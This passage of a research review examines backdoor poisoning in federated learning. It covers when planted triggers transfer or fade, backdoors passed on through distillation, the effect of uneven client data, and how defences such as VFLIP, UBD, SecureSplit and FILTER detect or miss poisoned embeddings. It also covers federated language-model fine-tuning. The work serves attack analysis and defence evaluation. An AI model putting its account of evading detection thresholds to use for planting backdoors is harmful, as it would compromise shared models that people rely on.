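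| Zhongyuan | Common class | 63.25% | 100% | 36.75 points |
| Zhongyuan | Rare class | 6.82% | 89.69% | 82.87 points |

The triggers worked on the finished models, even though an honest party contributed half of the features. The 100 percent result on Zhongyuan overstates their effect, because the model already gave most of those customers the target label.

Later changes to the model seem to have done little harm to the triggers. With the rare class as the target, attacks in pass 20 on LendingClub and pass 40 on Zhongyuan succeeded almost every time, so the triggers survived another 80 and 60 passes. Attacks near the end of training did worse. On LendingClub, their success rate was 5 points below the best result for the common class and 20 points below it for the rare class. If changes to the model were the main danger, early triggers should have suffered most, because they went through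 more of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that late attacks do worse because gradients become too small near the end of training to fit the trigger well.

A trigger fitted to a model's weaknesses might also work on a model that has never been poisoned, and Chen and colleagues do not report testing this. A trigger that keeps working therefore does not prove that a planted rule survived.

### A backdoor passed to a new model

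Knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher", changes the model far more. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) planted backdoors in teachers and then trained students of different designs on separate, unpoisoned data.

A trigger can work on a model that has no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a trigger from an earlier attack called ADBA made an unpoisoned teacher give the target label 94.41 percent of the time. It also succeeded on more than 95 percent of images in students trained to imitate that teacher's outputs. ADBA's success in a student is therefore poor evidence that the student inherited a backdoor. Wang and Zhao's trigger made the unpoisoned teacher give the target label only 4.89 percent of the time.

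After poisoning, the trigger succeeded 99.97 percent of the time in the teacher model and between 93 and 99 percent of the time in three student models trained to imitate its outputs. A backdoor can therefore carry over to a separate model, even when the trigger is absent from that model's training data.

But a backdoor that works in a teacher model may not work in its student. In another test, Wang and Zhao changed only the learning rate used to plant the backdoor. One teacher responded to the trigger 100 percent of the time, but its student did so only 3.64 percent of the time. Another teacher responded 99.87 percent of the time, and its student 97.43 percent.

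Wang and Zhao suggest that a high learning rate creates an isolated rule that affects the teacher only when the trigger is present. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs on ordinary images, which this rule does not change. A low learning rate changes those outputs slightly, and the student copies the change.

Liu and colleagues tested the same bottom and top models they had trained, so their experiments had no such step. Distillation would be a closer comparison if the insurer replaced its top model after the attacker stopped poisoning. A trigger that worked perfectly with the old top model might then fail with the new one.

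### How large is an ordinary training-test difference?

The training and test images of CIFAR-10 come from the same collection and have the same classes and style. In centrally trained models, learned triggers work almost as well on the test images as on the training images. In experiments by Li, Zhai and colleagues, BadNets and Blended succeeded on 100 percent of ordinary test images, and the label-consistent attack succeeded on at least 95 percent. The trigger that Feng and colleagues used in training succeeded on 99.5 percent.

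The margin model gives a rough estimate of the difference in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Suppose the model classifies a sample correctly when the sample's margin is above zero, and margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each accuracy then corresponds to a mean margin. The next table compares accuracy on training samples of the target class with accuracy on all test samples, using approximate figures for four passive parties.

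| Dataset | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training mean margin | Test mean margin | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% | 96.4% | 2.07 | 1.80 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77% | 65% | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

A shift of $s$ standard deviations can change a trigger's success rate by at most

$$2\,\Phi(s/2) - 1$$

The largest possible drop, from $\Phi(s/2)$ to $\Phi(-s/2)$, happens when the trigger succeeds on slightly more than half of the training samples. It is 11 percentage points on MNIST, from about 55 to 45 percent, and 14 points on CIFAR-10, from about 57 to 43 percent.

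Overfitting should help a fixed trigger by reducing the margins. But even if a shift of this size worked entirely against the trigger, one that succeeds on 90 percent of training dogs would not fail on nearly all test dogs. By the same measure, the fall of BadNets in OpenFlamingo from roughly 96 to 7.68 percent corresponds to a shift of about 3.2 standard deviations, about nine times the estimate for CIFAR-10.

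These estimates are for a linear model with two competing labels. A nonlinear top model could stop responding to a trigger after a smaller shift, as in the earlier example of a hidden unit that stays at zero. The accuracy figures compare one class with all ten, so the true shift for a particular class could be larger or smaller.

Two attacks compared by Chen and colleagues had very different success rates on the same training and test data. Both added random noise as a trigger to 1 percent of the LendingClub training records. In the first, the attacker could also change the labels of those records, and the trigger succeeded 99.35 percent of the time when the target was the rare class. In the second, the attacker could not change labels and instead manipulated gradients using a few known target samples, and the trigger succeeded 0.59 percent of the time.

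## Does uneven data between clients weaken backdoors in a shared model?

An attacker in horizontal federated learning can relabel its own samples, but it can use only those samples to plant the trigger. Researchers test the shared model on data that represent all the clients. If the clients hold different kinds of samples, the attacker's training data differ from the test data, even when all the photographs come from the same dataset.

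### Averaging and uneven data

In each round, the server usually combines the clients' models by taking a weighted average:

$$w_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_t^k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, $w_t^k$ contains the parameters that client $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the client's number of training samples, and $n$ is the total number of samples across these clients.

In a linear model, the trigger's gain (how much it raises the target label's score relative to the true label's) averages in the same way. Suppose two of ten clients are attackers and all ten have the same number of samples. If the attackers' models have a gain of 10 and the honest clients' models have a gain of 0, the averaged model has a gain of 2. All ten clients start the next round from that model, so the gain can build up over rounds unless honest training removes it.

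Researchers have two common ways of making the clients' data uneven. One is to limit the number of classes per client. Zawad, Ali and colleagues, whose 2021 paper *Curse or Redemption?* was the first systematic study of how uneven data affects backdoors, turn this limit into a heterogeneity index:

$$HI(c) = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C-1}$$

where $c$ is the largest number of classes a client may have and $C$ is the number of classes in the dataset. The index is 0 if clients may have every class and 1 if each has only one.

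The other way is to draw each client's class shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly divides a whole into parts. Its parameter $\alpha$ runs opposite to the index, so a small $\alpha$ means very uneven data. We can compare the two scales using the probability that two random samples from the same client belong to the same class, which averages $(\alpha+1)/(C\alpha+1)$ for $C$ classes. The next table shows how many equally common classes would give the same probability when $C$ is 10.

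| $\alpha$ | Typical deviation of a class's share from 10% | Equivalent number of classes | Comparable heterogeneity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 points | 1.8 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 12 points | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 9 points | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 points | 9.2 | 0.09 |

*MARS* (2025), a paper about defences, treats an $\alpha$ of 10 as even data.

### Evidence that uneven data weakens backdoors

Zawad and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, handwritten characters (FEMNIST) and tweets labelled positive or negative (Sent140). Half of the clients in each round were malicious and added the trigger to half of their samples. The researchers ran the experiment ten times at each value of the heterogeneity index, giving the malicious clients different data each time.

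As the index rose, the median success rate fell and results varied more between runs. Two other ways of making the data uneven, including the Dirichlet method, gave consistent results. The success rate excluded samples from the target class. Uneven data usually makes a model less accurate, which would tend to produce more accidental target labels, so ordinary errors are unlikely to explain the fall.

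Zawad and colleagues suggest that each client overfits its own few classes, and that the features of those classes then suppress the trigger. Attack success depended much less on how uneven the data was when the malicious clients trained on their poisoned samples at the end of local training instead of spreading them evenly through it, which supports part of this explanation. The overall class mix was the same in both cases, so some of the drop in attack success on uneven data probably came from local training that weakened the trigger before the client sent its update.

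The malicious clients' own data also mattered a great deal. Zawad and colleagues measured how far its class mix was from the overall training data with the chi-squared distance

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

where $O_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the malicious data and $E_i$ its share in all the training data. In one experiment, they gave the attackers a false picture of the overall class mix, and the attackers built their poisoned data to match it. The next table gives the success rates, in percent, by the distance between the false mix and the true one.

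| Dataset | Distance 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 91 | 45 | 33 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84 | 33 | 23 | 18 |
| Sent140 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The size of the effect is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Zawad and colleagues report a smaller fall, from 80 to 46 percent on average, at a distance of about 0.8.

This is the closest test in horizontal learning of the idea that a trigger fails because the attacker's data differ from the test data. However, the mix of classes changes here, but not the appearance of the images within each class. This is a form of class mismatch, which also weakened backdoors in central training when all the poisoned images came from one class.

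Mei, Li and colleagues found the same decline in *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios* (2023). They used the same index and ran ten experiments at each value, with a different target label each time. They suggest, among other explanations, that a trigger works only on the classes the attacker poisoned. Supporting this, the success of the same attacks became stable when the attacker also had artificial samples of the missing classes.

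But missing classes cannot explain the whole fall in the table. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with five equally common classes would be at a distance of 1. If the trigger worked perfectly on those classes and never on the others, it would succeed on about half of the non-target test images. At a distance of 0.9, the reported success rate is only 18 percent. An attacker with all ten classes can also be at that distance if one class makes up 38 percent of its data. Either way, the trigger must have weakened on some classes that the attacker had.

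### Why one study found the opposite

*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger backdoor when data is uneven between clients. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 88.83 percent of the time with even data and 93.69 percent with uneven data. These rates are averages over ten target labels, and the rate rose for nine of them. The table below compares the three studies.

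| | Zawad and colleagues | Mei and colleagues | Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fixed pattern, split among attackers | Block of random pixels | Faint pattern over the whole image, fitted to the shared model |
| Labels of poisoned samples | Changed | Changed | Unchanged |
| Attackers | Half of the clients in each round | 10% of all clients, at least one per round | 30% of all clients |
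| Uneven data | Several levels of the index | Several levels of the index | Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
| Effect of uneven data | Median falls, spread widens | Success falls | Average rises by 4.86 points |

The definition of success cannot explain the disagreement, since Zawad and colleagues and Hao and colleagues both leave out target samples. The degree of unevenness cannot explain it either, because an $\alpha$ of 0.5 corresponds to an index of about 0.67, well within the range where the other two studies found a decline. The share of attackers is also an unlikely explanation, because it was largest in the study by Zawad and colleagues, where the backdoors still became weaker.

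The type of trigger is a better explanation. In the study by Hao and colleagues, the attackers fit a separate pattern for each target label to the nearly finished shared model, which already contains information from every client's data. They also pool their patterns, so no single attacker's class mix determines the result. These patterns made an unpoisoned model give the target label 77.39 percent of the time, and poisoning raised this by 11.44 points, to 88.83 percent. The high success rate therefore comes mostly from weaknesses the model already had, whereas a fixed pattern works through a new rule that the model has to learn.

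Uneven data may have made those existing weaknesses worse. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 89.87 to 86.70 percent, but those extra errors would raise the average no-trigger rate by only about 0.4 points, by the earlier estimate for a useless trigger. Hao and colleagues could find out where the rest of the increase came from by testing the same patterns on an unpoisoned model trained with uneven data. Until then, their result does not contradict the evidence that fixed triggers are harder to plant when data are uneven.

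The direction of the effect can also depend on the attack, even within a single study. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, ordinary backdoors weakened as the index rose, but an attack they designed to affect only chosen source classes became more successful.

According to *MARS*, existing defences against backdoors generally work less well as clients' data become more uneven. For example, the defence FLAME countered one attack when clients' data were evenly distributed but failed completely when they were uneven. Honest clients' updates differ more when their data differ, so a malicious update is harder to recognise. When a defence is in use, a higher backdoor success rate on uneven data may therefore mean that the defence let more malicious updates through, even if each one planted the trigger less effectively.

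*Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) shows this problem of interpretation. With its defence in place on CIFAR-10, attack success was highest when the data were most uneven. The spread in attack success was 17.32 points at an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and between 2.87 and 7.78 points at 0.4 or more. The wide spread agrees with what Zawad and colleagues found without a defence, but the higher success rate does not.

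Results from larger pretrained models are also mixed. *FedGraph* (2026) concludes that uneven data strengthens backdoors in language models that clients fine-tune together. It reports an average success rate of 61.82 percent at an $\alpha$ of 0.1 under existing aggregation methods, although success was also high with even data. In *BadPromptFL* (2025), where clients jointly train prompts for a model that handles images and text, success stayed high at every $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

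### Attackers with images from other collections

Clients can also differ in what their images look like. *BAGEL* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests this in federated contrastive learning, where clients have no labels. They jointly train an encoder, a network that turns images into embeddings, to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same photograph and different embeddings to different photographs. Someone can later train a small classifier on these embeddings for a particular task. The attackers train the encoder to give every image with the trigger nearly the same embedding as a chosen image, such as one of a truck.

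Huang and colleagues first compared even and uneven data using STL10 images for all clients, with three attackers and seven honest clients in each round. They measured how often the target label appeared with the backdoored encoder and, as a baseline, with an encoder trained only by honest clients. When the attackers shared their targets, the backdoor raised this rate on the CIFAR-10 task by 81.7 percentage points with even data and 77.5 with uneven data. Uneven data made the increase smaller in all six combinations of attack and task, by between 2 and 12 points.

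In another experiment, the honest clients trained on CIFAR-10 while the attackers used images from other datasets. The table shows the percentage success rates of attackers with shared targets on three later tasks.

| Attackers' images | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 46.7 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| STL10 | 52.2 | 94.1 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet32 | 92.2 | 95.0 | 95.4 |

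Similarity between the attackers' images and the test images does not explain this pattern. Photographs of animals look more like CIFAR-10 photographs, many of which show animals, than like traffic signs or house numbers, yet the trigger worked much better on the signs and numbers.

Comparison with the first experiment suggests that the honest clients' training data affects the backdoor's success. In both experiments, the attackers trained on STL10 and the test images came from CIFAR-10. The trigger succeeded 93.3 percent of the time when the honest clients also trained on STL10 with even data, but only 52.2 percent when they trained on CIFAR-10. The honest clients' training probably kept correcting the encoder's response to CIFAR-10 photographs and had less effect on its response to signs and numbers.

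The attackers who used images from ImageNet32, a large and varied collection, largely avoided this loss. Huang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet32 is more likely to contain images similar to the honest clients' images.

### Triggers that resemble the target class

The trigger's appearance can matter even when it stays the same between training and testing. In *Color Matters* (June 2026), Herath, Zhao and Bagchi trained a model to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Two of the ten clients were malicious. These clients used an image editor to add black or white masks or sunglasses to some photographs, then relabelled them to make the model label black hair "blond" or blond hair "black".

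The next table gives mean success rates in percent. The matching colour is white for the blond target and black for the black target. The last two columns come from tests with a more elaborate attack and a defence on the server.

| Trigger and target | Matching colour | Other colour | Matching colour, defence | Other colour, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, blond | 91.7 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 71.8 |
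| Mask, black | 99.9 | 91.3 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Sunglasses, blond | 94.1 | 87.9 | 96.9 | 90.1 |
| Sunglasses, black | 96.6 | 93.0 | 97.7 | 94.9 |

The matching colour did better in all eight comparisons. Some of the differences are uncertain, especially for the black mask with blond as the target, where the success rate had a spread of ±11.10 without the defence and ±35.49 with it. But the more successful colour changed with the target, so one colour being easier for the model to detect doesn't fully explain the result.

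In the margin model, a white mask might have some gain towards "blond" before poisoning, because light pixels are weak evidence of light hair. Or the model might learn the association more easily during poisoning. Herath and colleagues do not separate these explanations. Testing the same masks and sunglasses on an unpoisoned model would show how much of the effect comes from colour alone.

### Triggers trained in pieces

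Zawad and colleagues used a distributed backdoor attack, in which several malicious clients each train with one piece of a trigger and the attacker uses the whole trigger at test time. Because the trigger differs between training and testing, one might expect the attack to be weaker.

Lian and colleagues tested this with a trigger made of four small bars. The same four attackers each used a single bar in one version and the whole trigger in the other. The 100 clients had uneven data ($\alpha = 0.5$), and the server selected ten of them for each round in the main setting.

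In the median model trained on pieces of the trigger, the most effective single piece succeeded 86 percent as often as the full trigger. In the median model trained on the whole trigger, it succeeded 19 percent as often. In 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, a single piece succeeded at least 80 percent of the time.

The margin model gives a simple explanation. Suppose the mean margin is 4 with a standard deviation of 1. If a model learns the whole trigger with a gain of 6, split equally among four pieces, each piece has a gain of 1.5. The whole trigger then succeeds 97.7 percent of the time, while a single piece succeeds 0.6 percent of the time. If each piece must work alone during training, it may reach a gain of 5 and succeed 84 percent of the time. The whole trigger then has a gain of 20 and almost always works.

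Adding pieces to the trigger between training and testing thus increases the gain, but removing pieces from a trigger that the model learned as a whole eliminates most of it. A researcher who tests only part of such a trigger could mistake this loss for a failure to transfer to new images.

The experiments also showed that the number of attackers usually matters more than splitting the trigger, contrary to a common belief about why distributed attacks succeed. Earlier studies compared several attackers, each using a piece of the trigger, with one attacker using the whole trigger, so they changed both factors at once. Going from one attacker to four, all with the whole trigger, raised success in every run of the main experiment, by 7.5 to 64.6 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same four attackers usually made much less difference when both versions had equally good training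 settings, and it could help or hurt depending on how the pieces were arranged.

### Fading after the attacker stops

A trigger that works well on test data can stop working if only honest clients continue the training. In the main setting of Lian and colleagues, the attackers could take part for 200 rounds and then left. The researchers measured the attack's success on test images when the attackers left and again after 100 more rounds with only honest clients. The next table shows the success rates, in percent, for four attackers with the whole trigger.

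| Dataset | Network | When the attackers left | After 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Simple fully connected | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 92.0 | 67.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Simple fully connected | 97.8 | 96.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 94.4 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.0 | 53.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 81.1 | 60.8 |

The trigger and the test data stayed the same, so the backdoor faded because the model changed. Honest clients have no samples with the trigger, so nothing in their training preserves the model's response to it. The simple networks hardly lost their backdoors, so fading depends on the model as well as on the number of rounds of honest training.

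In the earlier example of two attackers among ten clients, the backdoor can fade slowly at first and then faster. Suppose the attackers' models have a gain of 10 each round, and honest training removes 1 percent of the gain each round. The averaged model settles at a gain of about 9.6. After the attackers leave, the gain falls to 5.8 in 50 rounds and 3.5 in 100. With a mean margin of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the success rate is still 97 percent after 50 rounds but only 32 percent after 100.

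High success at the end of poisoning is also a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last. When the attackers took part in every round of a shorter, 20-round period, success on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 reached 92.0 percent but fell to 32.0 percent after 100 honest rounds. Huang and colleagues saw similar fading when attackers poisoned the encoder only once every 100 rounds, with success jumping in the round of each attack and then declining until the next. Lian and colleagues found that 12 of the 19 studies they reviewed did not measure success after a period of honest training.

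Researchers can distinguish fading from poor transfer by measuring the trigger's effect on training and test images when the attacker stops poisoning and again later. A backdoor that fades has a strong effect on both sets at first and then weakens on both, whereas one that transfers poorly already has a weak effect on the test images while the attacker is still poisoning. Fading probably does not explain why BadVFL fails in vertical systems, because that attack keeps poisoning until training ends.

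## What does a failed trigger mean for defenders?

A low success rate on test data does not prove that a model is safe, because it applies to only one trigger, one training setup and one target label. VILLAIN failed on CIFAR-10 under some groups' settings but worked almost perfectly under others'. Similarly, a trigger that fails when the target is a small class may work when the target is the largest one.

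The number of training runs also matters, since some triggers work with one random seed and fail completely with another. If a trigger has the same chance $p$ of working in each run, the probability that it fails in all of three runs is $(1-p)^3$, which stays above 5 percent until $p$ reaches 63 percent. Three failures therefore do not rule out a trigger that works in more than half of all runs. With ten failures out of ten, the limit falls from 63 percent to 26 percent.

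A dishonest passive party still supplies part of the top model's input for every prediction, so it may not need a trigger. Liu and colleagues' triggerless attack worked in the same systems where planted triggers failed. They also tested it against four existing defences. Two hide labels from the passive parties, and two remove planted backdoors, which this attack does not use. The attack still succeeded at least 77 percent of the time on every image dataset.

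Zhao and colleagues point out that excluding a party usually means rebuilding the whole system, so the insurer cannot easily remove one it suspects. A defence is therefore most useful if it can correct predictions while the suspected party stays.

### Testing a defence on a trigger that already fails

If a trigger succeeds only 2 percent of the time without a defence, almost any defence will appear to stop it. A researcher who reports only the success rate with the defence in place could credit a defence that does nothing.

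Partial failures can mislead in the same way. Cho and colleagues report that VFLIP reduced attack success from 84.4 to 7.57 percent on average. In one of their CINIC-10 tests, where the attacker had to guess the labels, the BadVFL attack by Xuan and colleagues succeeded 21.1 percent of the time without a defence and 13.9 percent with VFLIP. VFLIP removed only about a third of the attack's success, even though the defended rate looks low. Against VILLAIN with known labels on the same dataset, VFLIP reduced success from 99.97 to 2.34 percent.

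Dividing by the undefended rate should reveal this, but the details of the formula matter. Hu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *FILTER*, score a defence as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with defence}}{\text{accuracy without}} - \frac{\text{ASR with defence}}{\max(1/C,\ \text{ASR without})} + 1\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. A defence that stops the attack at no cost scores 1, and one that changes nothing should score 0.5. However, the formula never divides by less than $1/C$. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, VILLAIN succeeded 1.89 percent of the time on MNIST, which has ten classes. A defence that changes nothing there would score $(1 - 0.189 + 1)/2$, or 0.91. The problem hardly affects the results of Hu and colleagues, because nearly all their attacks succeeded more often than $1/C$ without a defence. The exception was BadVFL on a two-class credit dataset, with 42 percent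 against a floor of 50.

A failed trigger can also make a good detector look poor. Zhao and colleagues measured how well the size of an embedding separates triggered samples from clean ones. The AUC was close to 1 for effective attacks, but about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Liu and colleagues avoided testing older defences on failed triggers by using their two-party setting, but that setting probably left no honest embedding for a defence to compare with. Chen, Xiang and colleagues instead tuned two attacks until the attacks succeeded 88 to 100 percent of the time before testing their defence, UBD, in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (2025).

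### Three rates to report with the defended one

To show what a defence achieved, researchers need to report the attack's success rate without it, the no-trigger rate and how often the defence restores the correct label. They should measure the no-trigger rate with the defence on and off, because a defence can also change predictions on inputs without the trigger.

The next table shows why restored labels matter. It gives invented results for two defences on 1,000 triggered samples from outside the target class.

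| | Target label | Correct label | Another wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| Defence A | 20 | 850 | 130 |
| Defence B | 20 | 300 | 680 |

Both defences reduce the attack success rate from 90 to 2 percent, but with Defence B the model still misclassifies 70 percent of the samples.

Zhao and colleagues found results like those of Defence B when they tested eight defences in BVBench. They measured recovery, or how well the model classifies triggered test samples, by macro-F1 score. On Vehicle, a defence called VFLMonitor reduced attack success from 73.7 to 29.0 percent but also reduced recovery from 35.7 to 31.8. On Satellite, another defence, VFLIP, reduced recovery from 48.2 to 17.6.

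Some defences also ruined the model for clean samples. VFLIP reduced attack success on KUHAR from 20.5 to 6.2 percent, but the main-task score fell from 62.8 to 0.3. On NUSWIDE, attack success with VFLIP was 50.00 percent, and the main-task and recovery scores were both 41.94. A model that gives every sample the same label would produce this pattern. Its attack success would average 50 percent over two possible targets, and its main-task and recovery scores would match because adding a trigger would change none of its predictions.

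A model that has collapsed into predicting a single class can still have high accuracy. On a dataset of bank customers with two classes, Hu and colleagues report that FILTER reduced VILLAIN's success from 99.5 to 0 percent with an accuracy of 88.2 percent. Two quite different defences also reduced it to 0, each with an accuracy of 88.1 percent. If about 88 percent of the test customers belong to one class and the attacker's target is the other, a model that always predicts the larger class would match these results. Its share of restored labels would also be perfect, because every non-target customer would get the correct label. Macro-F1 on clean data would reveal the problem, because such a model would score only about 47 percent.

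### Thresholds learned in training

The difference between training and test embeddings may or may not explain failed triggers, but it is also a problem for defenders. Many detectors use training embeddings to set a threshold for what counts as normal, then apply it to new samples. If the bottom models have overfitted, clean test embeddings are more scattered than training embeddings, so more of them cross the threshold.

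Suppose a detector gives each sample an abnormality score, and the scores in each group are normally distributed. Clean training samples have a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the defender sets the threshold two standard deviations above the mean, at 14. Clean test samples have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 3, while triggered test samples have a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 2.

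| Threshold | Clean training samples flagged | Clean test samples flagged | Triggered test samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 93.3% |
| 17 | 0.02% | 2.3% | 50.0% |

False alarms are seven times as common on test data as estimated from the training data. If 100 of 10,000 test samples carry the trigger, the detector catches 93 of them but also flags about 1,570 clean samples, so only one alarm in 18 is real. Raising the threshold to 17 restores the expected false-alarm rate, but the detector then misses half of the triggered samples.

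Liu and colleagues tested a simple threshold of this kind against their own attack. Late in training, once the model is stable, the active party records the longest embedding it has received from each passive party. At prediction time, it flags and replaces any longer embedding. The table shows the attack's success rate, in percent, with four passive parties.

| Dataset | Without the check | With the check |
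|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.97 | 0.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.06 | 6.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.08 | 36.47 |
| CINIC-10 | 88.54 | 62.78 |

They attribute the weaker results on photographs to more widely dispersed embeddings. The threshold is the largest value seen in training, so a few unusual photographs can raise it. If a typical embedding has length 10 and the longest has length 12, the check flags any embedding more than 20 percent longer than the typical one. If the longest has length 30, an altered embedding can be almost three times the typical length without being flagged.

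The check therefore misses attacks when training embeddings vary widely and raises false alarms when test embeddings vary more widely than training ones. Liu and colleagues report only how often attacks still succeeded, so the number of clean samples the check replaced is unknown.

### How four defences separate poisoned from clean embeddings

VFLIP looks for disagreement between parties. After training, the active party trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, to predict one party's embedding from the others'. For a new sample, it predicts party $i$'s embedding from party $j$'s and measures the error:

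$$s_{j \to i} = \lVert \hat{e}_{j \to i} - e_i \rVert$$

If the error is more than 2 or 2.5 standard deviations above the training mean for party $i$, party $j$ votes against party $i$. VFLIP removes an embedding when more than half the parties vote against it, then reconstructs all the embeddings from those that remain.

This uses class mismatch to the defender's advantage, because the autoencoder has seldom seen the trigger beside the honest parties' embeddings of dogs.

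Cho and colleagues train the autoencoder on embeddings from the last pass through the training data, some of which may be poisoned, so they need no separate clean set. But they assume that fewer than half of the parties are attackers. Their voting rule removes an embedding only if more than one other party votes against it, so it could never remove anything with two parties. Zhao and colleagues report strong detection by VFLIP on Vehicle, which has two parties, so they must have adapted the rule. Even then, a defender cannot tell from a disagreement between two embeddings which one is wrong.

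UBD looks for two clusters within a class. For each label, the active party takes the training samples that the model classifies correctly and divides their embeddings into two groups. It treats the smaller group as poisoned and estimates the trigger by subtracting the average embedding of known clean samples:

$$\hat{d} = \text{mean(smaller group)} - \text{mean(clean samples of the class)}$$

It then adds $\hat{d}$ to clean samples from other classes. The label for which this works best becomes the suspected target, and the active party retrains the top model to ignore $\hat{d}$. The procedure always produces a suspected target, even if the model has no backdoor. It also needs clean, labelled samples from every class, for which Chen and colleagues set aside 5 percent of the training set.

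Against VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, the clustering found every poisoned sample and flagged no clean ones. On CINIC-10, it flagged 53 percent of the poisoned samples and 44 percent of the clean ones. If 50 of a class's 1,000 samples carried the trigger, the suspicious group would contain about 27 of them and 423 clean samples. Only 6 percent of the group would be poisoned, compared with 5 percent of the whole class. UBD still reduced VILLAIN's average success on CINIC-10 to 5.74 percent, with a spread of ±11.08. The clustering may have worked in some runs and failed in others, or the retraining may weaken a trigger even when the estimate is poor.

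Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, filter embeddings in every training round. They compress each combined embedding to two numbers with a method that keeps similar samples close together. They then expand it again with a nonlinear transformation that exaggerates the remaining differences. The active party finds the median of the transformed embeddings and the smallest radius $R$ around it that contains at least half of them. It keeps everything within

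$$R\left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the variance of the transformed embeddings and $\alpha$ is 1.5 by default. If $R$ is 10, the limit is 15 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, but only 11 when $\sigma$ is 8.5. The filter is therefore stricter when the embeddings are widely scattered, which Dou and colleagues take as a sign of poisoning.

The transformation accounts for most of SecureSplit's effect. When the original embeddings were filtered by the radius $R$ without it, VILLAIN still succeeded 61 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 6 percent against the full method. SecureSplit needs no clean reference set, but it relies on most training embeddings being clean. In the default experiments, the attacker poisoned 1 percent of them.

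FILTER starts late in training, after 85 of 100 passes in the experiments. One part of it looks for almost identical embeddings that come from the same party and have the same label, as happens when an attacker keeps sending one trigger vector. It gives these samples random labels.

The other part trains a new top model, at first only on the samples that the old one fits worst. A model with a backdoor usually fits its poisoned samples very well, so few of them reach the new model. FILTER then compares the two models' losses on each sample. A low loss in the old model and a high loss in the new one suggest a trigger. Near the end, FILTER shuffles the labels of the most suspicious samples to weaken any remaining backdoor, and the active party uses the new model for predictions.

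FILTER needs no clean reference set either, but the old model must have learned the trigger. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that FILTER may work less well against weaker attacks. On MNIST, for example, BadVFL succeeded 45.9 percent of the time without a defence and 27.3 percent with FILTER.

The next table gives VILLAIN's success rate (%) without and with each defence. The VFLIP figures are for an attacker who has to guess the labels.

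| Defence | Parties | Clean data needed | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFLIP | 4 | No separate set | 87.0 → 3.2 | 75.7 → 3.7 |
| UBD | 2 | 5% of the training set, with labels | 99.8 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 5.7 |
| SecureSplit | 4 | None, if most embeddings are clean | 76 → 6 | 73 → 4 |
| FILTER | 2 | None | 91.0 → 10.5 | 93.6 → 3.9 |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the networks, attack settings and numbers of parties differ. When Dou and colleagues tested VFLIP against VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, attack success fell only from 76 to 17 percent. Accuracy dropped from 84 to 76 percent, which they attribute to false alarms, whereas Cho and colleagues had found a loss of less than two points.

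Of the four defenses, only VFLIP inspects new samples at prediction time, so only VFLIP depends on a threshold set on training data and applied to test data. The other three avoid that problem, but they cannot flag an embedding that a party alters only at prediction time.

### Results under common conditions

BVBench includes VFLIP and UBD but not SecureSplit or FILTER. Zhao and colleagues tested four defences designed for vertical systems and conclude that all four rely, explicitly or implicitly, on clean reference embeddings. VFLIP's reliance is implicit because it tolerates some poisoned samples in its training data but would learn to accept the trigger if those samples were too common or too varied.

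UBD was ineffective in the benchmark even though it had clean reference data. The average success rate of nine attacks fell only from 73.7 to 72.1 percent on Vehicle and rose from 49.5 to 50.0 percent on PTB-XL.

These averages also have a weakness, because they include attacks that failed even without a defence. On KUHAR, six of the nine attacks succeeded less than 8 percent of the time without a defence, and a trigger with no effect would score 5.6 percent. The other three attacks account for most of the 20.5 percent average. Results for those three alone would show more clearly how well each defence works.

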